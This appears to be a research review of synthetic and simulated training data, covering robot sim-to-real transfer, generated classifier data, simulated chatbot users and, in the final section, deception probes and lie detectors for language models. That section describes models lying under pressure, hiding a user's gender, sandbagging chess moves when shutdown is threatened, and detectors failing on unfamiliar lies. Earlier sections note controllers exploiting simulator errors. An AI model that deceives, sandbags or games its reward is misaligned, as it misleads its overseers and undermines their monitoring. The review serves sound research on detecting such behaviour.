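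Simulated data may fall short because the simulator omits some real situations or because its data contains a misleading cue. A robot that never trained on wet floors may fail only on those, whereas one that navigates by the simulator's floor pattern can fail on any real floor. The comparison doesn't show which cause is responsible, but scoring the model separately on situations the simulator did and did not include can help.

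In one robot experiment, much of the benefit of simulation seems to have come from covering conditions that the real demonstrations lacked. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, taught a robot hand to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour. A controller trained on 100 demonstrations, in which a person steered the real robot, succeeded in 52% of 50 real trials. Adding about 1,500 simulated demonstrations raised this to 86%. Just over half of the trials involved lighting, belt speeds or objects that appeared only in the simulated data, and the gains were largest in those trials. The team did not train a controller on simulated data alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the real demonstrations still contributed.

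Simulation can also replace a large amount of real data. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes RCAN, a 2019 system that converts both simulated and real camera images into the same plain style before a robot acts on them. Trained without any real grasps, the robot picked up real objects in 70% of attempts. After training on 5,000 real grasps, it succeeded in 91%, about the same as an earlier system trained on 580,000.

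The order of training may also matter. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) compared training on a mix of simulated and real data throughout with training on simulated data first and real data afterwards. Mixing did better on all three tasks, with 92.5% success against 77% on the nut-assembly task.

### What simulators get wrong

The most visible errors are in textures and lighting. SplatSim, a 2025 system by Qureshi and colleagues, largely avoids artificial textures by building its images from reconstructions of real scenes. According to He and Xu, controllers trained on these images succeeded in 86.25% of real trials on average, compared with 97.5% for controllers trained on real data. Errors in the simulated physics may account for some of the remaining gap, because reconstructing a scene's appearance does not correct them.

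Simulated sensors often lack the flaws of real ones, such as lens blur and small errors in a camera's position. Liu and colleagues compared a simulator with ideal cameras to one they had matched to their robot, including the blur. The matched simulator raised the success rate by an average of 18 percentage points. They had also corrected its geometry, object masses and motor responses, so the cameras' share of the improvement is unknown.

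Contact forces are harder to simulate, because they change abruptly and depend on surface details too fine for a robot model to record. A camera also can't measure how stiff or stretchy a soft material is. He and Xu describe a 2018 experiment by Matas and colleagues in which a robot trained in simulation handled real cloth. It succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only about 40% of the time at folding diagonally and 47% at hanging the cloth up. He and Xu conclude that the robot had learned to see the cloth and move roughly as required, but not how the material behaves. The harder tasks would probably have lower scores in any case, so the simulator doesn't explain the whole drop.

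Rare events can be missing altogether. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined simulators that are neural networks, trained on recordings of a walking robot to predict what happens next. None of the 10,000 recorded moments was a fall. In some of the simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the controllers trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulator. The simulators had been accurate on held-out recordings, but those recordings contained no falls either, so they could not reveal the fault.

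### Controllers that exploit errors

Simulator errors are more dangerous in reinforcement learning, where a controller tries many actions and repeats those that earn a reward. If a mistake in the physics makes an action more rewarding than it should be, training steers the controller towards that action. Unlike a classifier trained on a fixed dataset, the controller produces its own data as it practises, so an error that it rarely triggers at first can come to dominate its training data.

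*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a small four-legged research robot. In early experiments, controllers earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet to slide it forward, but the real robot could not move that way. The researchers then sent rapid commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until the simulated robot stopped sliding.

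They later trained 2,304 controllers in simulation and tried about ten of them on the real robot, without further training. All walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot, so a developer who picked it would have missed several better ones. Some of the difference in ranking may be chance, since each controller had a single ten-minute run and the robot sometimes got tangled in its cables.

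Simulated scores were more useful in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where success in simulation and on a real robot generally rose together during training. The two results are compatible because simulated scores may be good enough to distinguish a half-trained controller from a trained one, but not to identify the best of several trained ones. On one demanding task, inserting a peg, the paper's method succeeded in only 42.5% of real attempts, compared with 32.5% for a more standard way of combining simulated and real data.

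Gaps in a simulator's training data can cause errors that a controller learns to exploit. In the study of learned simulators, the controllers that failed had moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of a controller that the simulator's original developers had trained. The recordings contained no data there to correct the simulators' errors, and no examples of failure.

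One precaution is to limit what the controller can do. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) trained a robotic fish in a simulator that needs little compute but is reliable only for moderate swimming motions. The controller could adjust a few settings of a swimming pattern but could not command the motor directly. In simulation, a controller that could command the motor directly used a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The researchers never ran that controller on the physical robot, so they can't say how badly it would have done, or whether a better model of the water would have worked as well.

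### Domain randomisation

Another precaution is to vary the simulator's details so much that a model can't rely on any particular setting. Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularised this method, which they called domain randomisation, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, even when other objects partly hid them, and a robot used it to pick things up from a cluttered scene. They suggested that with enough variety in training, the real world may look to the model like another variation.

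The method works by breaking the link between a detail and the answer. Suppose the target object is always red in simulation and nothing else is. A network can find it by colour and will fail when the real object is blue. If the simulator gives every object a random colour in each image, colour no longer helps. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats each image as the product of relevant properties, such as the object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the label $Y$ does not depend on an irrelevant detail $A$, and the simulator draws $A$ at random, then

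$$P_{tr}(Y=y\mid A=a)=P_{tr}(Y=y),$$

which is the opposite of the condition that defines a data artefact. The guarantee covers only the details that somebody thought to randomise. If the simulator draws every shadow with the same sharp edge, random colours will not stop a network from using the edge.

Developers also randomise physical properties such as mass and friction, as *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) explains. These properties do affect the task, though, because the right amount of force depends on how heavy an object is. A controller trained on many masses learns a compromise unless it can work out the mass from what has just happened. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot that estimates such properties from its recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second.

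*Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) lists three drawbacks of the method: it gives up accuracy for robustness, it often needs a lot of computing power, and no general-purpose simulator can represent the full range of real robots and their surroundings. Fixed ranges of variation also tend to give worse real-world results than ranges that adapt during training, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026).

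Randomisation still requires an accurate simulator. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that developers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that the random variations cover real-world conditions. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu describe, randomising the physics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking. The researchers first had to improve the simulated motors, and then randomised only what they still didn't know.

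The method was still among the most widely used in October 2025, when *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reviewed the field. By November 2026, He and Xu treated it as one tool among several. Developers also correct the simulator with measurements from the real robot, rebuild real scenes inside it, or train controllers that adapt as they move. They still choose how widely to vary each property mostly by trial and error, though language models can now propose the ranges. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) combined methods to train a racing drone in simulation, with corrections from real flights, and it beat human world champions.

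### Generated examples for classifiers

Developers can also create training data for a classifier with a generative model instead of a simulator. This is convenient when one class is rare, but adding generated examples only to that class causes the same problem as collecting each class from a different source. Raja Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Simplicity* with ultrasound images of the heart. They trained a network to distinguish views of two of the heart's chambers from views of all four, using 400 images of each. In the most extreme condition, every two-chamber image was real and every four-chamber image was generated.

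The network did well on new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy was close to zero on real four-chamber images and generated two-chamber ones. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so accuracy near zero means that the network was classifying images by whether they were real or generated. When each view in the training data was about half real and half generated, the source no longer predicted the label, and accuracy was consistent across all four kinds of image. The generated images were therefore good enough to use, and the problem was how the researchers had distributed them between the two views.

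The same problem appeared with handwritten digits, but accuracy fell more gradually as the source predicted the label more reliably. Raja Babu and colleagues suggest that networks rely more on the source when the real task is harder. This fits what is known about simplicity bias, but the digit experiment also used 15 times as many training images, a different network and a different generator.

A malware study contains the same imbalance. Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, had a language model produce imitation records of three families of malicious Android apps. The records list features such as permissions and system calls, and are not working programs. Five kinds of classifier then learned to separate malware from harmless apps, which were always real. The ranges below cover all five:

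| Malware family | Accuracy after training on real malware | Accuracy after training on generated malware | Real malware caught after training on generated malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankBot | 99–100% | 58–74% | 18–48% |
| Locker/SLocker | 97–99% | 50–57% | 1–18% |
| Airpush/StopSMS | 98% | 80–89% | 61–79% |

Half of the test apps were harmless, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers trained on generated malware raised few false alarms, at most 5%, but missed most of the real malware in the first two families. A classifier would behave this way if it had learned to call generated records malicious and real ones harmless, or if the generated malware it was trained on was too unlike real malware. Generating harmless apps as well would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Rollinson and Polatidis did not do this. The generated training sets for BankBot and Locker,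 with 392 and 301 malware records, were also much smaller than the real ones.

For Locker, a type of ransomware, two of the classifiers did worse than random guessing, with AUROCs of 0.38 and 0.35. They tended to rate real ransomware as less suspicious than harmless apps. One of the BankBot classifiers had a milder problem. It ranked almost all the real malware above the harmless apps (AUROC 0.983) but caught only 39% of it, because its cut-off was in the wrong place for real malware. A modest number of real examples might have been enough to correct the cut-off.

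Rollinson and Polatidis trained the language model on more real examples of Airpush than of the other malware families, and for longer. They think this improved the imitations, although Airpush may also be easier to imitate. Classifiers trained on both real and generated malware were between 96% and almost 100% accurate, but their test sets also contained generated malware, so these figures don't show how well they detect real malware. Classifiers trained only on real malware were already so accurate that there was little room for improvement.

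### When generated examples are too easy

Generated data can also fall short when an example's source is unrelated to its label, because the generated examples leave out what makes real cases difficult. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, studied photographs of casualties, which a rescue robot might use to recognise injuries. Their 362 "real" photographs showed actors and dummies with staged injuries. They used seven image generators to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. For comparison, they also expanded it by randomly distorting the existing photographs, a standard technique that requires almost no resources.

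No generator consistently beat the distortions across the five injury-recognition tasks. Images from OpenAI's generator gave the best result for severe bleeding, with an average recall of 82.5% (the share of each class that the classifier identified, averaged over the classes). With a different type of network, the same generator did 15 points worse than the distortions on that task. On a larger collection of photographs of welds, the distortions did better than all the generators, with 80.5% compared with 75.4% to 77.8%.

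To see why, Zhang and colleagues picked about 50 of the best images from each of five generators and gave them to classifiers trained on the distorted photographs. Recall was 11 to 45% higher on the generated images than on matched real ones. The generated images tended to show textbook injuries that were clean, well lit and seen from a convenient angle. Such images give the classifier more examples of what it can already recognise. Selecting the images by hand may have exaggerated the difference, since a person looking for clear, correctly labelled images is likely to choose easy ones.

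Text shows a similar pattern, with an exception. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, tracked how quickly and reliably a network learned each example during training. For judging sentiment and emotion, most machine-written datasets were easier to learn than human-written ones of the same size, but networks trained on them did worse on human text. On a five-point sentiment scale, they were 38 to 43% accurate, compared with 58.1% after training on human text. When Lago and colleagues kept only the third of the examples the network had learned most confidently, human-written data remained useful, while machine-written data generally became less so.

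Grammatical analysis was the exception, where the generated examples were harder to learn than the human ones. The language models often produced invalid sentence diagrams, and the researchers had to repair the structure of about 28% of the links between words. Networks trained on this data scored at most 24.9 out of 100 on human text, compared with 93.2 for networks trained on human annotations. The main problem was probably wrong labels rather than easy examples or a misleading cue.

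Zhang and colleagues cite other research in which generated images improved the classification of everyday objects and skin diseases. They suspect that generators do better when they were trained on many similar images, or when photographs follow a standard format. Their casualty photographs met neither condition.

### Telling synthetic from real

A developer with some real data, even unlabelled, can run a quick check before training the main model. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish synthetic from real examples, using equal numbers of each, and tests it on held-out examples. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the classifier did no better than chance. A high AUROC means that the two sets differ in some way, and inspecting the classifier's most confident predictions may show how.

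A high score does not necessarily mean that a model trained on simulated data will do badly on real data, because the difference between the two may be irrelevant to the task. In the theoretical study of cats and bears described earlier, a network could tell generated pictures from real ones almost perfectly, yet ordinary classifiers that did well on the generated pictures tended to do well on real ones too. When Liu and colleagues plotted how a controller for the conveyor-belt robot represented its camera images, the rendered images formed a separate cluster from the real ones, but adding rendered demonstrations had still raised the controller's success rate from 52% to 86%.

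How much a difference between simulated and real images matters also depends on the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) reversed the usual test by giving rendered images to models trained on photographs. A standard network trained on labelled photographs lost much of its accuracy. Models trained on unlabelled images lost much less, although they had trouble with objects seen from above. The rendered images also had unusual materials, lighting and fog, so the losses do not come from rendering alone.

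A low score can be misleading too, especially about coverage. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it never renders a wet floor, and that a share $m$ of real scenes has one. The best possible classifier can recognise wet floors as real but has to guess about everything else, so

$$\text{AUROC}=m+\frac{1-m}{2}=\frac{1+m}{2}.$$

If 5% of real scenes have wet floors, the AUROC is only 0.525, and a small test could easily miss the difference. Yet a robot that slips on every wet floor would fail in one real scene out of 20. A harmless trace of compression in every synthetic image, by contrast, could raise the AUROC to 1. The score reflects how often and how visibly the two sets differ, but not how much the difference affects performance on the task.

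Zhang and colleagues found that generators tended to help more when their images were closer to real ones, as measured inside a network, but they warn that this distance is not the same as a difference that matters for the task.

A high score is most worrying when the source also predicts the label, as in the heart and malware studies. The simplest correction in that case is to give every class the same mix of the two sources. Whatever the score, only a test on labelled real examples can show whether the model works. Those examples should include the rare situations that the simulator is most likely to have left out.

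## Simulated users compared with real people

A chatbot or customer-service agent has to do well over a whole conversation, so developers need many conversations to train it. One training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used about 100,000. At the $10 that the researchers later paid each participant in a trial, those conversations would have cost about a million dollars. Developers therefore usually have a second language model play the user. They give it a goal, such as returning a faulty appliance, and it writes the user's messages. Researchers also test assistants this way, because a simulated user can repeat identical tasks with every new model.

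An unrealistic simulated user can make an assistant look better in tests than it is, and training with one can teach the assistant to suit behaviour that real users don't show. Two studies from 2026 used real people to measure these effects.

### The same tasks with people and with models

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with people. In each of the benchmark's 165 tasks, a customer has a goal, such as booking a flight from New York to Seattle, and an agent with access to the company's records must handle the request within company policy. The researchers recruited 451 people through Prolific, in three groups that each covered all the tasks. They also had 31 language models play the same customers, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

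People were much blunter than the models. They used at most three words in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and included a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o three, partly because the agent at first failed to find the person's account.

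To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues built a likeness index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four of them concern behaviour: style, how much information the user gives and when, how the user expresses doubt and asks questions, and how the user reacts when something goes wrong. Each of these is an average over several measures. If a measure is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

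$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

GPT-4o gets 48 for politeness and 7 for short turns. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people at each level of task difficulty. The last compares the survey ratings that simulators and people gave the agent afterwards.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. About 42% of this gap comes from style and 23% from the survey ratings, but only 4% from the agent's success rates. Success rates with DeepSeek-V3.1 differed from those with people by about 12 percentage points on average, compared with 8 between groups of people. The index may therefore understate how useful this simulator is to a developer who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed.

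The index mostly compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety. If every simulated customer were polite in 15% of turns, the politeness score would be nearly perfect even if about 15% of real customers were always polite and the rest never were. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared the whole spread of behaviour for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. It also found a large gap, and combining simulators that behaved differently from each other narrowed it.

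### Easier customers

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators, it completed more, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to simulated customers supplying complete information early and staying cooperative when the agent makes mistakes, so that it rarely has to deal with vagueness or impatience. This explanation is plausible, but they did not change these behaviours one at a time to see which mattered.

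Four simulators that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people lowered the agent's success rate below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. One simulator, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. A success rate close to the one with real people is therefore weak evidence of realism, because a simulator could reach it by being too cooperative in some conversations and confused in others.

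The success rate also differs from what customers would report. The benchmark checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. Of the conversations that failed this check, participants considered 70.6% successful.

Even with newer models, agents still succeed more often with simulated customers than with real people. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4% of tasks when three leading models played the customers, compared with 63.6% with people. The success rate with people is identical to the one for the older GPT-5.2. If the researchers reused that result, part of the larger gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

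### People who were also acting

The people in this comparison were crowd workers who were also playing assigned customers, and they had no real air purifier to return. A real customer who wants a refund might argue for longer or know the order number. Workers who want to finish a paid job might write shorter messages than real customers. All the workers lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language.

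The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the conversations, and removed those it flagged for poor role-play or poor survey answers. One researcher had labelled 51 conversations by hand, and GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 labelled acceptable. If the screening removed unusually curt or careless customers, it made people look more like the simulators than they were. The score of 92.7 therefore measures how well groups of screened role-players agree, and real customers might score differently.

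### Better instructions and better models

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by asking it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the likeness index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

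*AutoSim* (2026) reported a similar result for a search system, where simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. After several changes to the prompt, including adding examples of real messages, a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.85.

More capable models are not reliably better at playing users. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a language model acting as judge found GPT-5's messages hardly more human-like than those of a model with eight billion parameters. This is probably because developers train these models to be helpful and explicit, which prepares them poorly to play users who are unhelpful and vague.

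### Training against different simulators

Whether this matters for training depends on how the resulting assistant does with people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this in an experiment where only the simulator varied. The researchers repeatedly started with the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and trained it by reinforcement learning in conversations with at most five user messages. Two language models scored each conversation, and the average score was the reward. The simulators all came from one model with 14 billion parameters, which the researchers used in four ways:

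- a plain role-player, which they prompted to act as a user with a given goal
- a role-player whose first message came from a real user
- a role-player with a real first message and a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user
- a fitted simulator, which they trained further to predict real users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models

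They then asked 283 people on Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants picked the better answer at each turn and continued from it, for at least five turns. A tie counted as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
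| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the plain role-player had no detectable benefit for these participants, even though it raised the assistant's reward in conversations with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The reward rose less with simulators the assistant had not trained with, from 60.9 to 72.9 with the fitted simulator and from 61.1 to 73.0 with a second one, fitted to a different set of WildChat conversations. The assistant trained against the first fitted simulator scored 82.5 and 82.8 with the two. It also had the highest score with each of the role-players, though its lead with the plain one was only 0.2 points.

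Testing with unfamiliar simulators ranked these assistants correctly, but it still showed a gain of 12 points where people noticed no improvement. The two models that supplied the training reward also scored these tests, so an assistant that had learned to get high scores from them would keep that advantage with any simulator. The human trial also covered only writing, while the simulated conversations covered a wide range of requests.

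### Personas, larger simulators and no simulator

The researchers used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations from WildChat with a checklist for each answer, to compare assistants trained with the other simulators. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 55.4% of comparisons against the untrained assistant. The win rate was 59.9% with real first messages, 61.3% when personas were added and 68.4% with the fitted simulator. It is uncertain whether the personas helped, because the assistant trained with them won only 51.0% of direct comparisons against the one trained with real first messages alone, within the margin of error of 2.8 points.

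Larger role-players brought no clear improvement. Larger fitted simulators did help, although most of the gain came from the largest. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fitted simulator won 56.8% of comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more typical of users, whereas a larger fitted model predicts real messages more accurately.

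In mathematics and coding, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator did not clearly differ from the one trained with the plain role-player. They differed most in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fitted simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist. What the particular user wants matters more in judging a story than in judging a mathematics answer, which is mostly right or wrong whoever asks.

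A simulator may also be unnecessary. The researchers used the same judges to train another assistant to write single answers within existing WildChat conversations. On WildBench it did about as well as the one trained with the fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. This method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single answers in existing conversations. Over whole simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator was ahead by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Much of the fitted simulator's benefit may therefore come from exposing the assistant to real users' language, which the original conversations also contain.

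### Why a predictable user teaches too little

For an assistant in training, the user is the environment. The assistant acts by writing an answer, and the user's reply creates the next situation it has to handle. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, accordingly put a user's reply in the same category as the web page that appears after a click. If $o_t$ is the conversation up to the user's message number $t$, and $a_t$ is the assistant's answer, the simulator determines

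$$P(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t).$$

Suppose users can reply in four ways: they accept the answer, reject it, misunderstand it or change their minds. Suppose also that real users do each a quarter of the time, while a simulated user accepts 90% of the time and gives each of the three awkward replies 3.3% of the time. In conversations with four replies, the simulated user accepts every answer 66% of the time, and a real user 0.4% of the time. A particular sequence of four awkward replies would occur about 390 times in 100,000 conversations with real users, and probably not once with the simulated one. Each awkward reply is 7.5 times as common with real users, but the whole sequence is over 3,000 times as common. The theory of coverage calls this the density ratio, and it grows with each awkward reply.

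The results fit this explanation. The researchers compared an assistant trained on the fitted simulator with one trained on a role-player given real first messages. In tests with the fitted simulator, the first assistant's lead grew as the conversation went on, but in tests with that role-player, the difference stayed about the same. Personas, like domain randomisation in robotics, add variety by hand and can only vary what somebody thought of.

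Training an agent with simulated users who leave out information does not always teach it to handle such users. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly removed sentences from a simulated customer's replies. On one retail benchmark with 40% of sentences removed, an agent trained on complete replies succeeded in 41.2% of tasks, and an agent trained with the same share of sentences removed succeeded in 39.2%. Across two benchmarks and two model sizes, training on incomplete replies did not improve results by more than the usual variation between runs.

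One reason may be that ordinary training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, including the one question that recovered a missing detail. Bao and colleagues raised their smaller agent's success rate on the other benchmark with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8% by comparing turns from different conversations that had reached similar situations. However, random gaps only roughly imitate what people leave out, and all the customers in these tests were simulated.

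### How far the training results extend

The assistants in the experiment with 283 people had three billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the researchers repeated only the automated comparisons at 1.5 billion. Of the assistants trained with role-players, participants tried only the one trained with the plainest, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed a benefit from real first messages or personas. WildBench draws on the same collection of chats as the fitted simulator, which may exaggerate that simulator's advantage on the benchmark. The human trial does not have this problem, but everyone in it wrote in English on one of three kinds of task.

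Phan and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with a much stronger role-player. They trained one agent against GPT-5.5 and another against a simulator they had trained on human conversations and users' reports of what they were thinking. The second agent did better with all nine simulators that neither agent had trained against, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 over eight kinds of task. No people took part in this comparison, so the size of the benefit with real users is uncertain.

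A trial with people shows that simulated users can be good enough for some purposes. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about details missing from a request for an image. A prompted model played the user. It had a full description of the image, answered only what the assistant asked, and varied in patience. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

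An unrealistic user can do less harm in this task because the user mainly answers factual questions, and the reward counted how many of the hidden details the assistant recovered rather than relying on a judge's overall impression. The study did not include a fitted simulator, which might have worked better still.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that prompted models convey the whole task but don't sound like users, while most fitted simulators sound natural but leave things out. This helps explain why fitted simulators did badly in the customer-service comparison but well in training. A customer who forgets to say which flight to change makes the task impossible, whereas someone chatting about a story can wander without doing much harm.

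Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, passed basic quality checks and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. For the best earlier simulator, 14.1% of conversations were valid. This was the same fitted simulator that had produced the assistant people preferred, so a simulator can produce mostly invalid conversations and still be useful for training.

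Their own simulator reached 46.2%. They rewarded it for covering the task and for fooling a classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones. With a fixed classifier, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to get the full reward for naturalness by writing fewer, longer messages, so they retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

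## Safety classifiers trained on staged or generated conversations

Companies that deploy language models want to monitor conversations for problems such as the model lying or a user asking a question that could lead to serious harm. A classifier for this needs labelled examples, but such conversations are rare in ordinary use and hard to recognise. Researchers therefore stage them by instructing or pressuring a model to lie, or have a language model write the whole conversation, including the user's messages. A classifier trained on these examples may learn to recognise signs of the staging, such as a prompt that assigns a role, and miss lies that a model tells without being instructed or pressured.

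Many of these classifiers are probes, which cost almost nothing to run because the monitored model has already computed the activations they read.

### From one staged lie to another

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple staged examples and tested them on more realistic conversations with Llama 3.3 70B, where the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes one of the tests. The model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, against company policy, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can admit this or lie.

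The tests contained honest staged replies as well as dishonest ones, so a probe could not have succeeded by recognising fiction alone. But the more realistic lies were still staged, and it is unclear whether a model playing a part means to deceive anyone. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say elsewhere. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see its prompts in real use, and most of the models judged most of the prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure facility and is under pressure to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it with stage directions about its own posture and voice. Asking a model whether a prompt is plausible may itself raise suspicion, but Gemini wrote the stage directions without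 being asked that question.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later tested Goldowsky-Dill's probe and two other detectors that don't read a model's written reasoning. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt induced the lies, the detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models that the researchers had trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, and Goldowsky-Dill's probe scored 0.52. Some of these models used the user's gender in their advice but denied knowing it when asked.

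Goldowsky-Dill's probe also failed when a model was only prompted, not trained, to keep the gender secret, so an unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make that probe fail. A new probe by Cooney and colleagues did well on the prompted version and badly on the trained one, so the training must have made a difference too. A fourth detector, which read the models' reasoning, still scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning mentioned the secret, which gave that detector a large advantage.

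### Lies from the models themselves

Detectors might also do badly on new lies because the monitored model did not write their training examples. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by collecting about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings.

They defined a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false. To check what a model knew, they asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure. When the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the cases with all the available information and removed borderline ones. In a chess setting, for example, the prompt warns the model that its rating is close to a limit and that exceeding it means permanent shutdown. The model then picks the wrong move in a two-choice puzzle and stands by it when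 asked to reconsider, though it solves the same puzzle without the threat.

Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the other half. On the kinds used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the unfamiliar kinds, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and combining more kinds of lie in training did not raise the AUROC on the unfamiliar kinds.

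The transcripts may have contained enough evidence to detect the unfamiliar lies, despite the low score on them. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it about lying. However, it was judging its own answers, which may have been easier to judge than Gemma's.

Detectors transferred unevenly between kinds of lie. One trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII art did well on deliberate failures at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that transfer followed surface similarity rather than an underlying intent to deceive. But the ASCII and chess lies are also similar in substance, since in both the model pretends to be less able than it is. Without a separate measure of surface similarity, this pair can't show which similarity mattered.

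The prompts may reveal the label. In the published chess example, the honest answer follows a prompt that describes a skilled player, and the lie follows a threat of shutdown. If this example is typical, a detector could do well on chess by recognising the threat, without learning anything useful about factual lies. A partial-input test, which gives the detector only the prompt, would show how far this is possible, but Hopkins and colleagues do not report one.

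### Labels that may not mark lies

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, the model chooses a wrong option marked with a star and justifies it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. The researchers label this a lie about its reasoning, but the model may be inventing a plausible reason for a choice it can't explain. The detector, a fine-tuned version of the same model, might then be unable to learn the difference. Models were in fact better at judging a transcript when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. That could also be because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

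Some of a model's false answers may be reflexes rather than attempts to mislead. Smith and colleagues compare them to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Similarly, a model that changes its answer to agree with a user may only be reacting to the wording of the question.

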